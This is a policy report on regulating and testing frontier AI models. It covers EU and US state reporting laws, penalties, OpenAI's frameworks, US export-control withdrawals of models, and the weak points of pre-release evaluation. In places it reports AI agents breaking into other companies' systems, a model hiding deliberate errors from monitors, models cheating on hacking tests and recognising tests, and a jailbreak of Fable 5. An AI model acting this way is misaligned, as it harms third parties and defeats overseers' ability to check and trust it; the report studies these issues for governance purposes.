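| Place | What it files, and with whom | When | What the public sees | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
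| EU | Notice to the Commission and a model report to the AI Office | Notice once it knows the model will qualify; report by release, or up to 15 business days later | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | 3% of turnover, here $600 million |
| California | No filing with the state for the release itself; a transparency report on its website | By release | Safety framework and transparency report | $1 million per violation |
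| New York | A disclosure statement with the new office; a transparency report on its website | Statement before release, report by release | The same two documents, and the company's name on a state list | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois | A disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency; a transparency report on its website; a redacted audit report to the agency and the Attorney General | Statement before release, report by release, audit every year | The same as in New York, plus the redacted audit report | The same as in New York |

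The disclosure statements name the company, its main owners and its contacts, but don't include test results. The company must also send each state regular confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

State officials therefore usually start with the same system card the public sees, while the AI Office should have a fuller document. The state laws are more useful to customers, researchers and journalists, who see little of what the AI Office receives.

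If the company discovered two weeks after release that the model had deceived its monitors in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. All three states would require it to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

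### Who can punish a developer, and who can stop a release?

A regulator may have the power to require a report but not to punish a false one, and even with both powers it may be unable to stop a dangerous release.

| Place | Require a report | Punish a false or missing report | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office, which can also test the model | The Commission, by fining the developer | The Commission, by requiring the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
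| California | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and internal summaries | The Attorney General, by suing | Nobody under SB 53 |
| New York | The new office | The Attorney General, by suing; the office can also impose fines over disclosure statements | Nobody on the basis of test results |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency | The Attorney General, by suing; the agency can also impose fines over disclosure statements | Nobody on the basis of test results |

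New York and Illinois forbid large developers from deploying a model without a current disclosure statement. But a company whose model had failed every safety test could still file one. A company that didn't file would face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a business with over $500 million in revenue.

California once came closer to giving a regulator grounds to stop a release. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

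Large developers already routinely publish system cards, and they have been giving the AI Office information since 2025. The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss a developer's methods and ask for improvements. It expects to use its formal powers when these talks fail. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that other European bodies, including the European Data Protection Board, have called for strong enforcement.

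The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine, a compulsory test or a withdrawal under the new powers. The AI Office may have privately persuaded a developer to change something, but outsiders couldn't easily tell. The main public example of a government keeping a model off the market is the US government's use of export controls to block Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

California has gone furthest, by suing a developer. It opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the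 public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a much older and broader legal claim. A court can order a defendant to end a nuisance, so the case could in principle restrict OpenAI's conduct more than a fine under SB 53 would. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

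The Hugging Face incident also exposed a gap in SB 53, which may not require developers to report a real intrusion that hurts nobody. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, but according to Pho, the state didn't consider this serious enough to require a report. Under the law, a critical safety incident normally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

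After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A lower reporting threshold would help, but officials also need good evidence. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't specify what a developer must investigate after an incident or what evidence it must keep. This gap could matter a great deal, since the outside team that examined the Hugging Face incident had no chance to question the model involved.

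### How OpenAI turned its practice into a legal document

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework. It serves as the safety framework that SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the one that the EU's code requires. Like the Preparedness Framework, it covers cyber offence and weapons, but it also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

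Much of OpenAI's new framework restates its Preparedness Framework in legal terms. Tier 2 for weapons has almost the same definition as the older framework's High threshold, and Tier 3 for cybersecurity closely matches Critical. OpenAI puts its assessment results in a model report for the EU, which it treats as the equivalent of California's transparency report. It also publishes details in system cards.

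OpenAI assigns its EU duties to OpenAI Ireland Limited and its Californian duties to OpenAI OpCo LLC. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether the EU model report for its most capable models needs an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

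The new framework also bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework, so breaking this rule could now lead to a penalty. But only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that requirement is probably harder to enforce. California could still act if OpenAI made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

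In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI didn't publish risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 release or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

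The complaint is weak for cybersecurity, because OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, and anyone who compares the two definitions can work out that it belongs in Tier 3. The framework also sets no tiers for manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release handles it better.

The omission of loss of control is more serious. A Tier 2 model performs about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. According to Astra's system card, a monitor missed most of the deliberate errors that OpenAI had told the model to hide. OpenAI may have had good reasons for placing Astra in Tier 1, or it may have concluded that the model was in Tier 2. Readers needed to know which tier it chose, and SB 53 requires a summary of the results of any assessment a company makes under its framework.

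OpenAI has a possible defence, because in its framework it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, so the Midas Project can't ask a court to decide whether that wording is a sufficient defence.

### Does the law make voluntary promises binding?

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework faced mainly criticism. California's attorney general can now seek a penalty. New York's will be able to do so from January 2027, and Illinois's from January 2028, when that state's duty to publish and follow a framework begins. The state laws also require reports from companies that might otherwise publish nothing. In the earlier example of eight developers, those with bad results could stay silent and be mistaken for those that hadn't run the test. Once all eight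 have to report their assessments, readers have reason to be suspicious of a missing result.

The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's law to securities regulation, in which officials require companies to disclose risks and leave investors to judge them. This approach has an advantage for AI because tests change quickly, and benchmarks written into law today might be useless within a year. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance for a similar reason.

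The disadvantage is that developers still choose the tests and decide how much risk is acceptable. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards and only requires a developer to describe whether and how it manages catastrophic risks. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models that solve 30% of a set of weapons-related tasks. The first has promised extra safeguards at 20%, and the second at 50%. If both release without the safeguards, only the first has broken its framework. Because the law makes that promise binding, the first company has a reason to promise less next time.

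Vague language further reduces the legal risk. OpenAI says in its framework that it "may" consult outside experts, and an auditor would find it hard to show that the company had broken such a promise. A developer can also change its rules, but must publish and justify any important change within 30 days. In theory, it could loosen a threshold on March 1, release a model on March 10 and explain the change on March 31. Such a sudden change would look bad, but it might be legal if the company found a plausible justification.

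Regulators may also struggle to judge what they receive. Christoph reports that the AI Office's unit for the most capable models is small, and that there are even fewer qualified independent evaluators. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission believes it has built the structures and expertise it needs. In California and Illinois, the agencies that receive the reports mainly deal with emergencies, and they will need people who can tell good elicitation from bad. New York plans to fund its office by charging developers, which should at least make it easier to hire such people.

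The fines are the weakest part of the state laws. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* limits the penalty under SB 53 to $1 million per violation. An earlier version would have allowed $10 million, according to a legislative analysis by the California Legislature. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales. If following its framework meant a delay costing $100 million, the company would save $99 million by not following it and paying the fine for one violation. It would take 100 violations for the fines to match the cost of the delay.

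The EU's maximum fine changes that calculation. If the same company risked a $600 million fine, a one-in-six chance of paying it would cost as much on average as the delay. The deterrent depends on the Commission being willing to fine companies close to the maximum, which it hasn't yet shown.

A broken promise can expose a developer to more than the fine, because its published framework can be used as evidence in other cases. If a company has told the public that it won't deploy a model with unacceptable risks, an attorney general can compare that promise with internal documents obtained by subpoena. California's suit against OpenAI, which alleges deceptive safety claims, may show how much weight courts give such statements.

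## How has the US government used model testing to hold back releases?

The EU and the states let a developer release a model before anyone has approved its test results. Congress hasn't passed a similar national law, yet in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. Officials had worked with both companies before those launches, but the public knows very little about what the officials found.

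| Date in 2026 | What happened | Known test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary testing framework | None in the order, which followed Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | One reported way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 26 | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request | OpenAI's own briefing on the model |
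| July 1 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned | Unclear |
| July 8 | The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | Unclear |
| Early August | Officials completed the framework but didn't publish it | The order makes the benchmarking secret |
| September 29 | Six companies signed the White House Accord | None about a particular model |

### Testing by agreement

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, but voluntary agreements continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these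 agreements didn't provide for public information about the tests and left out other leading developers.

On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit under NIST, does the testing. Officials were not blocking releases at that point, though the Washington Examiner expected their reviews to affect how and when new models reached the public (*Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*).

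### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

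Just Security's legal analysis, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, explains that the 30-day period comes before a developer gives a covered model to selected partners, although people often wrongly describe it as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on March 31, the government could have access from March 1. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so ordinary customers might get it in April, in December or never.

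The order also sets no score that would justify a delay and gives no official the job of deciding whether to delay a release. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous because it could help make a biological weapon or deceived its users might not count as a covered model.

According to the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not rule out blocking a release. Another section preserves whatever authority existing laws give federal departments, and the Commerce Department used such authority ten days later.

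### Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On June 12, the company received an export control directive suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The directive did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic concluded that it had to switch them off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality.

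Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told the company orally about a possible jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic found that other public models could also detect them without a jailbreak.

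Anthropic was defending its own product, and one demonstration doesn't show the most a technique can do. The same request might reveal serious flaws in other code. But defenders make requests like this every day, so a safeguard that reliably blocked such requests would make the model much less useful for repairing software. To justify a recall, the government needed evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. If the government had such evidence, it didn't share it with Anthropic that day.

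In the weeks before the launch, the government and other groups had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. It isn't clear whether the government's testers considered the safeguards good enough for release.

Officials gave a somewhat different explanation. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which quotes these remarks, adds that the jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon. The article also criticises the government for acting without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

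If the problem was the jailbreak, Anthropic could have fixed it and asked for another test. But no test result could have helped Fable 5 if the problem was that the government's own computers weren't ready, because the weakness wasn't in the model. Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days, which is consistent with either explanation.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had been planning an open launch, so OpenAI's own process had presumably found the safeguards good enough for general release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

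OpenAI briefed officials on the model's abilities. Officials may also have tested it themselves under the earlier agreement with NIST, but they don't appear to have published a result or explained what they learned in the 12 days between the preview and the approval, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay let the government find a problem, gave defenders time to prepare, or did neither.

The preview closely resembled the arrangement in Trump's order, with the government and selected partners getting access before everyone else. But agencies had until August 1 to design that arrangement, and they had not yet done so when OpenAI began the preview. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that day that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

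### How a voluntary test becomes a condition of release

When METR finds a problem in a model, it can publish a critical report if its agreement allows, but the developer still decides whether to launch. The developer may respond very differently to a government that runs the same test, because the government has other powers over the company.

Suppose sharing a model early and limiting its launch for two weeks would cost a developer $100 million. If the developer refuses, it expects a 25% chance that the government will order the model offline, which would cost it $600 million in lost sales and departing customers. Refusing would cost $150 million on average, so the developer agrees to an officially voluntary test. If the government couldn't take the model offline, refusing would cost nothing.

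A clear standard would give the developer another choice. If the developer knew which weakness worried officials, it might spend $20 million on a repair that cut the chance of an order to 5%. Launching on schedule would then cost $50 million on average, half as much as waiting. But if the standard is secret, the developer can't easily reduce its risk by making the model safer. It therefore has less reason to fix the model and will probably do whatever officials ask, which gives the government more power over it.

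The government doesn't have to make a threat to hold back a release. OpenAI said only that it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it may have thought the request reasonable. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. That seems likely, since the whole industry was discussing it.

Besides export controls, the government gets this power from being a large customer. Since February the Defense Department has been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Under Trump's order, officials also help choose which organisations get early access to covered models, and a developer may not want its best customers left out.

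### The secret framework

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4 that the White House had completed the framework on time and was discussing the next steps. The White House had still not published it by September 10, according to CBS News. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things the public still didn't know, such as which models the framework covered and who had seen it. It was also unclear whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. This mattered more after reports in September that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give Britain's AI Security Institute their new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

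The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The government produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents.

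The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that had seen them could train its model to do badly so that it wouldn't count as a covered model. Attackers might also learn which systems the government was most worried about. But the order calls for only the framework's "benchmarking process" to be classified. The government could publish how it chooses trusted partners, how long a review lasts and how a developer can challenge a decision without revealing the questions.

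### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI might have been able to explain some of the government's decisions, but it lost much of its independence in 2026. In April, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department deleted the description of the new testing agreements from its website without saying why.

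On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as part of a fight within the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on June 30 to let CAISI publish its research where possible. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, which suggests that concern about secrecy was not limited to Trump's opponents.

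The pause was apparently still in effect in November, three months after officials had finished the framework. By then the government had renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The unit had no permanent leader, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

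Former officials said that CAISI's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a plan to move three senior officials there because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The move could give the testers more influence and perhaps more money. It could also make it harder for them to report results that the president's advisers don't like. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether that has happened.

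### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

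Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring it. The reported commitments don't require a company to delay a release, publish an audit or let the government test a model. On the same day, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development, about three months after it took two models off the market.

On December 3, officials met the companies to set dates for the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The controls should ensure that models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", a sensible priority after the summer's hacking incidents. The companies will only "aim" to have the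 board committee meet by the end of January.

An outside auditor could be an improvement for companies that don't have one, though much depends on what the auditor sees and whether anyone outside the company reads the report. Illinois's audit law has penalties, so it may affect the same companies more than the accord does.

### Protection, licensing or favouritism?

The security argument for early access is strong and resembles the one for Project Glasswing. Hospitals, banks and government departments could use a few weeks' warning to repair their systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting critical infrastructure among the order's aims. This argument supports a short delay even when a model has passed all its developer's tests, because the danger depends on how well prepared everyone else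 is. It doesn't support an open-ended delay, or explain why the public can't know how officials will decide when to end one.

Critics from different political positions say that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation stresses that developers can't find out the requirements. The Center for American Progress objects that Congress never explicitly authorised the system, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. "Licensing" is a fair description of June and July, when one company lost access to its market and another waited for approval. It is less clear that the term fits the months since. OpenAI presented the delay of GPT-6 Astra in August as its own decision, and there is no public record of officials forcing another American model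 off the market.

Secret rules also make favouritism easy. In one of the Center for American Progress' hypothetical examples, the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. In another, the president blocks a model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Just Security is more worried about large developers, which could help write the rules and use them to keep out smaller rivals.

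The treatment of Anthropic could be an example of favouritism, but the evidence is mixed. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and it gave the company an order but made a request to OpenAI. However, the official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic had turned down a request first. OpenAI also had to limit its launch, which is hard to explain if the only aim was to hurt Anthropic. Anthropic also got its models back in less than three weeks.

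*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) warned a month before the order that any approval system would invite this kind of abuse. Loesel argues that China began by asking companies to register their algorithms and later withheld approval until it was satisfied with what their models would say. He would rather have developers voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, without needing the government's permission to launch. But if the government finds a serious danger and the developer launches anyway, a voluntary system leaves officials to improvise with powers that Congress created for something else, which is roughly what happened with Fable 5.

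Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company wanted mandatory evaluations for developers of advanced systems, and that no lab should make such decisions alone. Neither company is neutral, because large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than their smaller competitors can. Still, they are probably right that a public law would be better than the current arrangement, because it could limit both the developers and the officials who test their models.

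### What the courts and Congress haven't settled

Trump's order doesn't rely on a particular law, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block an attempt to turn it into a permit requirement. The directive against Anthropic is harder to challenge because the government cited its national security authorities. A court might have to decide whether officials can use export controls to take a model away from Americans as well as foreigners, and how much evidence they need. No court appears to have ruled on either question. Anthropic complied with the directive, and now that its model is back on sale, it has little reason to spend years suing the government that will review its next one.

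Congress has several proposals but no settled plan. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill that would require evaluations of certain models before release and a draft that would set up security testing and transparency rules. It also notes that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and provided no new money for the work. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in the summer of 2026, also address some of these problems. The accord leaves open whether its steps will become law "over time".

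The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, as long as the government discloses the restriction, the developer can challenge it in court, and perhaps Congress can overrule it. Such a law would also need a standard of evidence. If officials had needed a written technical finding to withdraw Fable 5, they would have had to explain what an attacker could do with the jailbreak but not with GPT-5.5. If their real concern was that government systems weren't ready, they would have had to say so and estimate how long the repairs would take.

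## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

Anyone who releases a model after testing it is predicting that it will behave acceptably in wide use. Probably the most direct public check of such predictions is OpenAI's comparison of forecasts for several ChatGPT models with how the models behaved after release.

### Checking forecasts against real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) started with real conversations between users and an earlier model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new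 model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real figures.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble in the past, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. That comparison covers only forbidden content, because the older tests don't measure the other categories. Such prompts may still be good for finding a model's weak points, but they are evidently poor at predicting whether ordinary users will see more or less of a problem.

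The simulation did less well when compared with a much simpler baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

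The study's results suggest that tests before release can help predict common faults in ordinary chats. Its comparison of forecasts with outcomes left out business customers and OpenAI's coding tool, and it provides little evidence about catastrophes. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

Outsiders can use the same method, though less accurately. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes it as a way for governments and independent researchers to study realistic behaviour. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data.

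### Weak elicitation

A model often needs a lot of computation to finish a long task, but testers have to limit how much it uses. They usually set the limit in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. If the limit is too low, the model looks less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' estimated time horizon in hacking from about 2 hours to 14. AISI defines the time horizon as the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, while METR uses 50%. The lower limit was too low to judge models on some tasks. For example, one simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

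Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. AISI's estimate of the trend in hacking ability over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A developer that tests each new model at the same token limit as the last could therefore badly underestimate how much its models have improved.

More computing helps models on some tests but not others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found large gains in hacking and mathematics, but on a set of medical questions the models stopped improving within the usual computing limit. In the hacking tests, the model also got confirmation when it succeeded. This feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether an exploit works, but less so for someone following a model's instructions for making a weapon.

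AISI now tests models at several budgets and checks whether the score has stopped rising, to correct for weak elicitation. If it hasn't, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Safeguard tests have a similar weakness when testers try a fixed list of attacks. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind report in which attacks that didn't adapt to a defence gave false confidence in it.

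### Contaminated and saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if a model saw its questions or answers during training. The model's score then partly reflects memory. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of hacking or biology, and safer than it is in a test of refusals.

A single benchmark can both overstate and understate a model's ability. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had dropped it. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, which inflates scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82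 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. A capable model could fail these problems unfairly. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because it had seen relevant material in training.

Evaluators try to avoid contamination by writing private problems or using very recent ones, as OpenAI did with new browser flaws for GPT-6 Astra. These methods don't prevent cheating, which also inflates scores. When AISI analysed its hacking tests in July 2026, it found that every model had tried to cheat at least some of the time.

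Saturation is another problem, because a saturated test can't measure the full abilities of the best models. A model may therefore be more dangerous than its score suggests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses a saturation scale on which 1 means that the top models are practically indistinguishable. The general benchmark LiveBench scores 0.99 on this scale, and the much harder Humanity's Last Exam scores 0.22.

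Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but this takes time, and in the meantime they need other evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. People who use a model every day may well provide better evidence of its abilities than a saturated benchmark, but the survey was small and all the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

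### Too little time

Testers with only a few days try fewer situations and have little time to investigate odd results, so they usually miss problems and make a model look safer. Apollo Research received one version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, according to a system card passage that Ivanov quoted on an online forum. Anthropic released the model in February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. With a few more weeks, Apollo might have been able to build tests that were harder to recognise.

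Time also limits how carefully people read results they already have. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it gave the search to AI agents, which found three. In August it discovered records that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The evidence therefore existed before Anthropic released the model, but the company didn't find it until about seven months after the incident.

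Evaluators can gain time by testing earlier checkpoints or by working at the developer during training, though an early checkpoint may behave differently from the final model. They can also keep testing after launch, when the results are too late to inform the release decision but can still inform a decision to restrict or withdraw the model.

### Testing something other than the product

Developers often test a model by sending it questions directly, but customers may use it inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools or divides its work among several copies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy on six models, with and without three kinds of scaffold. Two changed the average score by less than two percentage points. The third, which broke each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points.

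Individual results varied widely around that average. On the sycophancy questions, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A developer couldn't have predicted the effect on one model from the effect on the other.

Some of the change came from the measurement rather than the models. The third scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions alone could move a score by about 5 to 20 points. The tests were also of everyday faults, so they don't show how a scaffold would affect a model's help with weapons.

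A mismatch between the tested model and the released product can make the product look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model tested without tools may be much more capable once it has them. A model tested without the classifiers that will protect the public version, as is often done deliberately, looks more dangerous than the product. Evaluators can correct for both problems by also testing the final version with its real safeguards, but they don't always manage to. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI tested the model, and a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking that the final ones worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

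### Evaluation awareness

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would after release. This usually makes it look safer than it is, but it can also make it look more dangerous, because a model may do something reckless after working out that the people and computers in the test aren't real.

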